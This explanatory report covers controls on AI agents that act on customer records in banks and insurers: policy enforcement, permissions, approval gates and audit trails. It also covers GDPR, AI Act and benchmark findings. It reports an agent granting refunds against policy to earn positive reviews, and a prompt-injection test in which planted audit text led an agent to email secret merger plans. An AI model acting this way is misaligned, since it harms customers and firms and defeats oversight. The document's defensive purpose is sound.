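# AI agents that act on customer records in regulated firms: policy enforcement, permissions, human approval and action records

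## What a workflow agent does in a customer record system

Banks, insurers and health providers store customer records, open cases and past messages in a customer relationship management (CRM) system. For a long time, only staff and simple programs with fixed rules changed anything in it, but firms now also connect workflow agents to it. A workflow agent is software in which a language model (an AI system that takes in text and produces text) chooses the steps of a business task and carries them out through tools. It can look up a customer, answer a complaint, issue a refund or prepare a credit decision. In a regulated firm, most of these actions fall under rules about money, privacy or fair treatment. To keep the agent within those rules, firms enforce company policy on each action, tie permissions to known identities, require human approval at chosen points and keep a complete record of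 what happened.

Agents of this type are ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to catalogue 30 prominent agents and classed 13 as enterprise workflow agents, meaning business platforms that automate office tasks. Eight of the 13 act through CRM connectors and record updates. The index excludes tools that a company builds only for itself, such as a bank's in-house agent.

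### Instruction, output, tool call, result

A language model cannot open a customer record on its own, so a separate program does that for it. At the start of a task, the program gives the model the firm's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools. A tool is often a wrapper around an existing interface to the firm's systems, with a description of its purpose and inputs (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body). The model responds with either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request to another system, such as "create refund, €180". The program passes the request on and adds the result to the model's input, for example that the refund went through or that no such transaction exists. The model then produces its next output. This cycle repeats until the model gives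 a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, breaks one turn of this cycle into five operations. The program collects an observation *o*, such as a customer's message, and retrieves any relevant memory *m*. The model proposes an action *a*, which the program draws from a probability distribution π(*a* | *o*, *m*) that gives the likelihood of each action given that message and memory. A checking component validates the proposal. The program waits for this validation before it executes the tool call and updates its memory for the next turn.

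The same message can lead to different steps on different days because of the probability distribution. The validation step matters more for a regulated firm, because the firm can add its own checks there before the model's proposed action affects the customer. Some checks cover only the form of a request. A tool's schema, which specifies its inputs, will reject a refund with no amount, but it will accept a refund of €1,800 just as it accepts one of €180.

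### Chatbots and fixed-rule automation

A chatbot that only answers questions could tell a customer how to dispute a charge, but the customer or a member of staff would still have to file the dispute. Staufer and colleagues write that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. Someone has a chance to notice a chatbot's wrong answer before anything changes, but an agent's wrong tool call may already have put an error in the database by the time anyone notices.

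Older automation, such as robotic process automation, also changes records. Boinodiris and Parker, in *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, describe it as an earlier form of software agent, in which a software robot runs specific tasks such as payroll processing or database administration. It works well with a web form that has a "new address" field but can't handle an email that mentions a new address halfway through a complaint about something else. An agent can handle the email, but South points out that the firm then loses the clear and auditable sign of what the user wanted that a click or a completed form provides. The agent has to infer this from free text, and sometimes from images or recordings.

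The distinction between fixed workflows and agents is less clear in practice than in definitions. Many enterprise products let staff lay out a fixed sequence of steps on a screen and put a language model inside some of them. The result is a workflow agent because the model still chooses some of the actions.

### The case of Ana

Ana, an invented customer of an EU bank, holds an account jointly with Ben. She writes to the bank that the same €180 charge appears twice on the account. In the same message, she gives a new postal address and asks the bank to raise her card limit from €2,000 to €5,000. Jonas is the staff member handling the case, and bank policy requires approval of any refund above €100.

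A tool call that changes a record, moves money or sends a message is a write action. A call that only fetches information is a read. The agent's steps, in order, are these:

| Step | What the agent does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the customer | Searches the CRM and matches the sender to Ana's record | Read |
| 2. Read the account | Fetches recent transactions and the current card limit, and looks for the double charge | Read |
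| 3. Draft a reply | Produces the text of an answer, which stays inside the bank | Text only |
| 4. Send the reply | Sends the message to Ana | Write action |
| 5. Refund | Creates a refund of €180 | Write action |
| 6. Change the address | Replaces the postal address in Ana's record | Write action |
| 7. Prepare the limit increase | Gathers the relevant facts and recommends an answer to Jonas | Decision support |

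Decision support is output meant to inform a person who then decides, although EU law can sometimes treat a recommendation as the decision itself. Raising the limit to €5,000 would be a separate write action. Saving the draft or the recommendation in the case file also changes a record, but neither affects Ana until somebody uses it.

Whether an action reads or writes data is a rough guide to its risk, and Xu similarly places read-only queries at the low end and writes and payments at the high end. But a read can still expose private information, as when reading a joint account reveals Ben's spending as well as Ana's. Writes also differ in how easily they can be undone. The bank can change an address back, but it cannot recall a replacement card already posted to the wrong house. Risk also depends on the order of actions. The reply goes out before the refund, so it can safely confirm that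 the bank has received the complaint, but promising the €180 would commit the bank before anyone had approved the payment.

Somebody who had broken into Ana's email account might well ask for both a new postal address and a higher card limit. Each request is routine on its own, so an agent that handles them one at a time could miss that together they may indicate fraud.

Customer messages also carry the risk of prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in a message or record as an instruction. The model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's words as text in the same input and does not reliably distinguish them, so a sentence planted in an email can lead to tool calls that neither the bank nor the customer wanted. Xu therefore argues for constraints on the agent's actions in addition to any filtering of the text.

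### What goes wrong without each control

Amla (2026), in *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale*, describes a customer service agent that began approving refunds in violation of company policy. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises a report by Barbara Booth for CNBC, appears to describe the same case and adds that the agent granted the refunds to get positive reviews. The story is an anecdote, and Amla's employer, the IT services firm Kyndryl, sells consulting in this area, but the mechanism is plausible. If the refund rule exists only in the model's instructions, it influences the output but doesn't bind it, and Ana's €180 could go out without approval. Policy enforcement checks every tool call against the firm's rules outside the model. The policy enforcement point intercepts the call, the policy decision point judges it, and the enforcement point carries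 out the decision.

A refund rule does not stop an agent from opening the wrong record. If the bank gives its agent a login that reaches every customer, a search for Ana's name could return another customer with the same name, and the agent could quote that person's transactions in its reply. The agent could also find the right account and then open Ben's personal record, which it does not need for the case. Permissions tie each request to a known agent acting for a known person and limit it to the data the task needs. Vendors now sell this as a feature. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* reports that OpenAI's Frontier platform, which connects agents to CRMs and is used by adopters including the insurer State Farm, gives each agent a defined identity and explicit permissions.

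The limit increase could go wrong even if the agent has the right record and valid permissions. Suppose Ana's message arrives on a Saturday, and the agent uses a tool that sets card limits to raise hers to €5,000 based on a four-year-old income figure. Jonas finds out on Monday. Existing products allow this. Staufer and colleagues report that staff configure enterprise agents by hand, but a new email or database change can then start many of them, with no human involvement during the task. HubSpot's Breeze agents, one of their case studies, require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. An approval gate holds a chosen action until an authorised person allows or refuses it.

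Three months later Ben complains that letters about the joint account are going to an address he has never seen. The CRM shows the change under Jonas's name because the agent used his login, and Jonas does not remember the case. Nobody can now find out whether Ana gave that address, the agent misread her message, or Jonas typed it himself. According to South, other systems often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, which leaves gaps in accountability. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not establish from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs, though the vendors may have the function and not document it. A complete record preserves who took each action, under whose authority and under which policy, in a form that shows any later tampering.

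The controls depend on one another, as the refund shows. The policy check needs to identify which agent is asking and on whose behalf, which it learns from the permissions system. The refund goes to an approval gate because the policy check finds that €180 exceeds €100. An approval is of little use unless the bank can establish that Jonas gave it and that he may approve refunds, so the gate relies on identities too. The record can contain only what the other controls send to it, but without it the bank would struggle to notice that a rule was badly written or that Jonas approved everything he saw.

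In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) likewise propose a single project covering identification, authorisation, delegation and logging. In February 2026 they were still asking the public how to bind an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions.

### How widely firms use such agents

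Salesforce, a large CRM maker, counted 7.2 billion tasks done by its AI agents and features in the quarter it reported on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). The restated figure for the previous quarter was 4 billion, according to Faisal's *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (2026), which adds that the number measures use, not what customers pay. The count covers every industry and does not distinguish changing an address from summarising an email.

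Most published figures for EU banks cover AI in general rather than agents. The European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that 99% of EU banks use some form of AI. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. It also reports that Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank, said most current uses have limited autonomy, though agents are starting to take on more discretion.

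*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 196 firms. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which covered agents in detail. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Forty-six percent had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The regulators present these figures as evidence about the firms that took part. However, CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. The two surveys probably mean different things by "autonomy".

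Ana's bank is ahead of most firms in the UK figures in its use of agents. The most common use, at 80%, was decision support, which includes Ana's limit increase. Only 16% of the 105 firms used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% used them, or expected to in the coming year, to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes. Although 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

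## When advice to a decision-maker counts as the decision itself

Ana's limit increase is meant to be decision support, with Jonas making the final choice. In an automated decision, software decides the outcome, and no person has any real influence on it before it takes effect. EU data protection law restricts automated decisions about credit. A bank that makes them needs a specific legal ground, and it must explain the result and usually offer the customer a human review. If Jonas decides with the agent's help, most of those duties don't apply.

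An agent's output can count as a decision even if the firm calls it a recommendation. Suppose the agent sends an employee recommendations with a "confirm" button, and the employee presses it two hundred times a day. The employee is formally the decision-maker, but the outcomes would be the same without them. Many duties under the EU's AI Act apply whether or not the employee really decides, because they depend mainly on what the system is for.

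### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency in the case. Under the ruling, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effect is legal or similarly significant.

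The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Automated processing includes profiling, which means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data, for instance to predict their economic situation or reliability.

Ana's requests differ on the last condition. A correct change of address hardly affects her in the required way. Refusing the €180 refund is harder to classify, because it could deny her money she has a legal right to. The limit increase is the clearest case. If her card is a credit card, a higher limit means the bank lends her more, which is close to the example in the preamble.

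When all the conditions are met, Article 22 prohibits the decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the customer, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the customer's explicit consent. The prohibition applies even if the customer never objects. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Even when an exception applies, an insurer can base an automated decision on health data or other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

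The bank must also tell customers that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Customers can ask for the same information later.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to its partners, which made the actual decisions.

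The CJEU rejected an argument that any vendor of decision support could make, that it only advises and its customer decides. The court held that a calculated score can itself be a decision. The calculation was profiling, so the processing was automated. Whether the score had a significant effect depended on what lenders did with it, and the referring German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score already counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

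The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, because it would have made no decision. The lender could not give her one either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. OQ would therefore be unable to get the information the GDPR entitles her to.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, nobody disputed that credit refusals fall under Article 22 or that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. It was less clear whether a score is a decision, and on that point the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A score that lenders often overrule might therefore fall outside the ruling.

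It is unclear how far the ruling applies within a single firm. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the argument about missing information depended on that. Ana's bank runs the agent and employs Jonas, so it has all the information it would need to explain the decision. A court could still hold that the agent's recommendation is the decision, because it determines the result as the score did.

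Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 also treat a decision as solely automated if the human involvement is only token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If Jonas lacks that authority or competence, or doesn't consider all the relevant data, his click may not count as meaningful human involvement. The decision would then be solely automated, whatever the answer to the SCHUFA question.

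Neither the ruling nor the guidelines give a percentage at which reliance becomes "strong". Suppose the agent recommends refusal in 1,000 cases and staff refuse 990 of them. That looks a lot like "almost all cases", but it could also mean that the agent is usually right and that staff checked each file and agreed. To tell which is true, the bank would need more than the agreement rate. It would also need to know what staff looked at before they agreed and whether they catch the agent's errors.

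### What the bank must be able to explain

The CJEU returned to automated credit checks in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the CJEU what the firm had to provide.

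The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because few customers could understand it. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen reads the judgment to mean that a detailed description of every processing step would not be enough either, and that the explanation has to relate to the individual case.

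A firm that wants to refuse access because of trade secrets must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

This is difficult for a bank whose agent relies on a language model. If Ana asks why the bank refused her, the model can easily produce a plausible paragraph about her income and spending, but that paragraph is written after the refusal and may not describe what caused it. It is also hard to tell her how different data would have changed the result, because the model may give different answers to the same data on different days. This would be much easier if the agent only collected the facts and a fixed formula calculated the limit. The bank could then change the income figure, run the formula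 again and tell Ana what income would have been enough.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed so far. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

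Member states' governments discussed a more cautious version in the Council of the EU. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. It also clarifies that, under the contract exception, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help Ana's bank. Under a strict reading of the current text, the bank would struggle to show that it needs to automate the decision on a credit limit, because Jonas is able to make it.

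The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position too. A draft report in Parliament largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In October, Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) gave February as the expected date for Parliament's position. That may be optimistic, because Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, has since reported in *Digital Omnibus* that divisions within Parliament's largest political group led to a pause in its negotiations.

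### The AI Act

The AI Act places its most demanding duties on high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that can make a system high-risk. These include evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. They also include some public decisions on access to healthcare services and the triage of emergency patients. The list does not include Ana's refund and change of address, or the settlement of a motor insurance claim.

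A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the decision. Under the Act, a system can qualify if, among other grounds, it performs only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory task for an assessment. An agent that checks whether Ana has attached a payslip and files it could qualify. A vendor that relies on the exemption must document its reasons.

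The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so an agent that reads Ana's transactions and summarises how reliably she handles money is profiling her, even if it recommends nothing. The agent would be high-risk even if the bank called the summary preparatory. The exemption therefore leaves out much of what would make an agent useful for credit decisions.

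Banks often buy general-purpose agents that their vendors did not design for credit. If a bank uses such an agent to assess creditworthiness, the bank can become the system's provider under the law and take on a provider's duties. These include preparing technical documentation and assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A bank could become a provider without noticing, by adding credit assessment to the agent's instructions.

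Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
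- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each credit decision. A bank could satisfy it by having trained staff who monitor the agent and can intervene, and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. It would then also need to meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

A firm that uses a high-risk system is its deployer and must follow the provider's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious incidents and suspend use if the system presents a risk. The firm must tell customers when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Before first using the system to assess credit or to price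 life or health insurance, the firm must assess the effects on fundamental rights.

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies to decisions that are not solely automated, so Ana could have it even if Jonas reviewed her case carefully and refused.

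Most of this is not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported both dates while the amendment was still under negotiation.

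The amendment also relaxed the separate duty on staff training. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. The amendment kept the original start date of 2 August 2026 for the duty to make people aware that they are dealing with AI. Since then, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know this, unless it is obvious. The rule covers an agent that replies to Ana by email, even if the agent plays no part in credit decisions.

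### The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and in judging this, firms must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The rules, which took effect in February 2026, allow firms to automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly restricted. A UK bank could therefore automate Ana's limit increase more easily than her EU bank could, but it could not avoid the safeguards by having Jonas approve the recommendations without reviewing them.

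The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Instead, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give people a right to the specific principal reasons when a lender refuses them credit, including when it refuses a customer's request to raise an existing limit. The right applies whether a person or an agent made the decision. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. FINRA, the industry regulator for brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority. It suggests that firms consider where to place a person in the process and how to track and restrict agents' actions. FINRA's existing rules on supervision apply whatever technology a firm uses.

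Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government's media and technology authority IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises firms to limit an agent's powers before deployment and to identify where a person must approve an action, such as when it is high-stakes or irreversible. It also advises them to check whether that oversight remains effective, because reviewers may come to trust an agent too much. The framework covers agents in general, so its advice applies to Ana's refund and change of address as well as to her credit limit.

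### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An agent can also create obligations for a firm through what it tells a customer, even when it makes no decision about that customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered what the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt when he asked about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

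Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

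The ruling does not bind other courts, even in Canada, and an EU court would apply different law to Ana's case. But its reasoning, that a firm is responsible for what its system tells customers, is not specific to airlines or Canada. If the agent wrote to Ana that her limit would rise to €5,000, she might book a holiday relying on it, and the bank could hardly argue that the message was only a recommendation to Jonas.

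### Ana's limit increase in three versions

Suppose the agent has read Ana's transactions, assessed her finances and recommended an answer to her request. Jonas may then decide after his own check, confirm the recommendation within seconds, or never see it at all. The EU rules apply as follows:

| Rule | Jonas decides after his own check | Jonas confirms within seconds | No one looks |
|---|---|---|---|
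| GDPR: bank needs an Article 22 exception | No | Probably | Yes |
| GDPR: bank must explain the logic of an automated decision | No | Probably | Yes |
| Consumer credit rules: Ana can request an explanation and a human review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act: high-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The consumer credit rules come from a 2023 EU directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The rules give customers these rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person makes the final decision. The AI Act's duties apply in every version because the agent profiles Ana.

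If Jonas checks the account himself, he notices that the income figure is four years old and asks Ana for a recent payslip. He might settle on €3,500 instead. The agent has saved him some work but hasn't determined the answer. It would be different if he read only the agent's summary, because the agent would then have chosen which facts he saw. Article 22 could also apply again if Jonas refuses almost everyone whose outside credit score is too low, because the agency that produced the score may then have made an automated decision itself, as SCHUFA did.

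When Jonas confirms within seconds, the CRM shows that an authorised employee approved the increase. No EU rule sets a minimum review time. A few seconds might be enough for a simple request, but not to read several months of transactions or question an income figure. Article 22 probably applies here, although the CJEU has not ruled on a recommendation that stays within one firm. If so, the bank would need an exception it may never have thought to secure. Ana's request for a higher limit is not explicit consent to an automated decision, so the bank would have to argue that automation was necessary for the contract.

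If no one reviews the decision, Article 22 almost certainly applies, even though Ana asked for the increase and is unlikely to complain. The bank can still automate the increase lawfully if it has a valid exception and offers the required safeguards. But Ana's explicit consent wouldn't solve the problem with the income figure. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the consumer credit directive requires a fresh assessment based on updated information before a significant increase in credit. Raising her limit from €2,000 to €5,000 based on what she earned four years ago would probably breach both.

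## How company policy is enforced on each action

Ana's bank could guard against use of the four-year-old income figure by forbidding agents to raise a credit limit based on income data more than twelve months old. It could put this rule in the model's instructions, which influence the output but don't guarantee that the model follows the rule, or in a separate component that checks every tool call and has access to the age of the figure.

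### Rules inside and outside the model

The easy option is to put the policy, such as a refund manual, in the instructions that the model receives at the start of each task. The model can usually understand the manual, including vague parts such as "be generous with long-standing customers". But everything else in the model's input, including the customer's message, also affects what the model does and can lead it to depart from the manual.

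*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a separate check adds. In one experiment, an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly old model, summarised documents and emailed the summaries. Its instructions told it not to send confidential data outside the firm. An attacker had planted text about a mandatory compliance audit in one document, and in all five tries the agent emailed the attacker secret merger plans. With the paper's enforcement system, FORGE, in place, the agent leaked no secrets and still finished its harmless tasks. In another experiment, agents needed a supervisor's approval before they queried a US drug database. With the rule only in their instructions, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, and their final answers were just as accurate.

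For Ana's refund, a check outside the model works like this:

1. The model outputs the tool call "create refund, €180".
2. The policy enforcement point, which sits between the agent and the bank's payment system, intercepts the call before any money moves.
3. It sends the policy decision point a description of the request: which agent is asking, on whose behalf, for what action, on which account and for how much.
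4. The policy decision point compares the request with the bank's rules and returns a decision, usually with a reason.
5. The enforcement point carries out the decision. It passes the call on, holds it for a person, or returns a refusal that becomes part of the model's next input.

Separating policy decisions from enforcement is useful because a bank has many systems but wants one set of rules. Its CRM, payment and email systems can each have an enforcement point, and all of them can query the same decision point. When the bank lowers its refund threshold, it changes one rule at the decision point.

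### Roles, attributes and policy as code

The simplest rules attach permissions to roles. Under role-based access control, Jonas and every other case handler may create refunds because of their role, whether the refund is €80 or €180. Under attribute-based access control, permission also depends on properties of the person, action, record and circumstances, such as the amount or the type of account. The bank's €100 threshold is an attribute-based rule.

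Firms can write both kinds of rule as code and keep it outside the applications it governs. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, exists for this purpose. A Cedar rule for the bank's agent might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"create_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 100 };
```

The rule lets a refund agent create refunds of up to €100. Cedar denies any request that no permit rule covers, so it denies the €180 refund. The bank can also write forbid rules, and one matching forbid rule overrides all permit rules. Cedar can only return allow or deny, so to send the €180 request to Jonas for approval, the bank would have to add a step, such as a second query that checks whether the refund may go ahead with approval.

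Open Policy Agent is an older, general-purpose alternative; the "agent" in its name does not refer to AI agents. Its rules are written in a language called Rego and can return any structured answer, including "send to review".

Amazon Web Services sells this kind of enforcement as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which it announced in December 2025. A firm connects its tools to a gateway, which checks each of the agent's calls against rules written in Cedar before forwarding it. Staff can describe a rule in ordinary English, and the service translates it into Cedar. They can also run the rules in a log-only mode to see what the rules would have blocked. None of the tests below covers the product, although one includes Cedar.

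Writing policy as code lets a firm test it. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, recommend running stored cases through a new version of the policy before it goes live and reviewing every case whose outcome changes. If Ana's bank raised its threshold to €200, her refund would appear among those cases as newly allowed, and someone could check whether the bank intended that.

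### How well agents follow policy unaided

A separate policy check would add little if models followed written policy reliably. The usual test of whether they do is τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench") from Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a policy manual and a set of tools. In the airline part, the agent searches for flights, changes bookings and issues refunds, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*. The agent has to refuse when customers ask for things the manual forbids. A run passes if the database ends up in the right state and the conversation meets the task's written conditions.

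The best of 142 models scored 80.0% on the airline tasks in a run that OpenRouter's *Benchmarks* dates to 6 November 2026. Errors in the tasks probably account for part of the missing 20 points. Princeton University's *Benchmark* counts 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench as faulty, for example because the answer key is wrong or the policy contradicts itself, and τ²-bench may have inherited some of these faults. Sierra has since released a corrected successor, τ³-bench.

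Banking looks much harder. In τ-Banking, the agent must first find the relevant policy in a large collection of internal documents. Sierra put the room for improvement at about 63 percentage points, which means the best agent completed only around 37% of tasks per try. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models to build agents for the same two fields. When each task was given its lowest score across three builds, the best results were 68% for the airline and 24.3% for the bank. These scores reflect skill at building agents as much as obedience to policy, but the gap between the two fields is similar.

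Average scores also don't show how consistent an agent is. Pass^4 is the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all four of four tries. More generally, if an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* tries at a task, its pass^*k* for that task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the chance that *k* tries drawn at random from the *n* are all successes. Sierra introduced repeated tries in 2024, when agents based on GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try and about a quarter eight times in a row.

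Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and its tries are independent. Its pass^4, the chance that it succeeds on all four tries at a task, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. An agent that always succeeds on nine out of ten tasks and always fails the other also averages 90%, but its pass^4 is 90%. A bank can't tell from the average alone which of these agents it has bought.

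The table shows unaided airline results. Those for the first three models come from *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), and those for the other three come from Palumbo and colleagues. The middle column is the average raised to the fourth power.

| Model | Average per try | pass^4 if all tries were independent | Actual pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 64.0% | 17% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 44% | 72% |
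| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 24% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 38% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 16% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 46% | 76% |

Actual pass^4 is far above the figure expected if tries were independent for all six, so failures cluster in particular tasks. That is fairly good news for a bank, because testing is more likely to catch a request that the agent nearly always gets wrong than one it gets wrong occasionally. But Ana asks only once, so the average per try is a better guide for her, and even at the highest average in the table, more than one run in six fails. Newer models have come out since these tests, but OpenRouter's November result does not suggest that the airline tasks have become easy.

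### Deny, review or allow

VeriWeave Govern is an enforcement layer with a third outcome besides allow and deny. It can send an action to review, which holds the action for a person. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues describe a request as *x* = ⟨*a*, *o*, *r*, *p*, *c*, *E*, *t*⟩: the agent, the operation, the resource it affects, the purpose, the context, the evidence submitted and the time. Each of the firm's rules has a condition, an outcome and a list of the types of evidence it requires. If *Q*(*x*) is the set of rules whose conditions the request meets, the decision is:

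- **deny** if any rule in *Q*(*x*) has the outcome deny;
- otherwise **review** if any rule in *Q*(*x*) has the outcome review, if required evidence is missing, or if *Q*(*x*) is empty because no rule covers the action;
- otherwise **allow**.

The order in which the firm wrote its rules does not affect the decision, and adding a permissive rule cannot overturn a denial. Rules require particular types of evidence, so ten loosely relevant documents do not make up for a required one that is missing.

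Suppose Ana's bank has a rule that allows refunds of duplicate charges if a transaction report shows both charges, a rule that sends refunds above €100 to review, and a rule that denies refunds to any account other than the one charged. Her request and some variations on it would come out as follows:

| Request | Transaction report | Decision | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| €180 to the joint account | Yes | Review | The amount is above €100 |
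| €80 to the joint account | Yes | Allow | Only the allow rule matches, and its evidence is there |
| €80 to the joint account | No | Review | Required evidence is missing |
| €180 to another account | Yes | Deny | Deny beats review |
| Waive next year's card fee | – | Review | No rule covers the action |

No document can change the first decision to "allow". The report shows that the bank charged Ana twice, but the review rule exists so that an accountable person approves the payment. The rule sets an escalation floor, which is the least human involvement that policy requires, whatever the model proposes.

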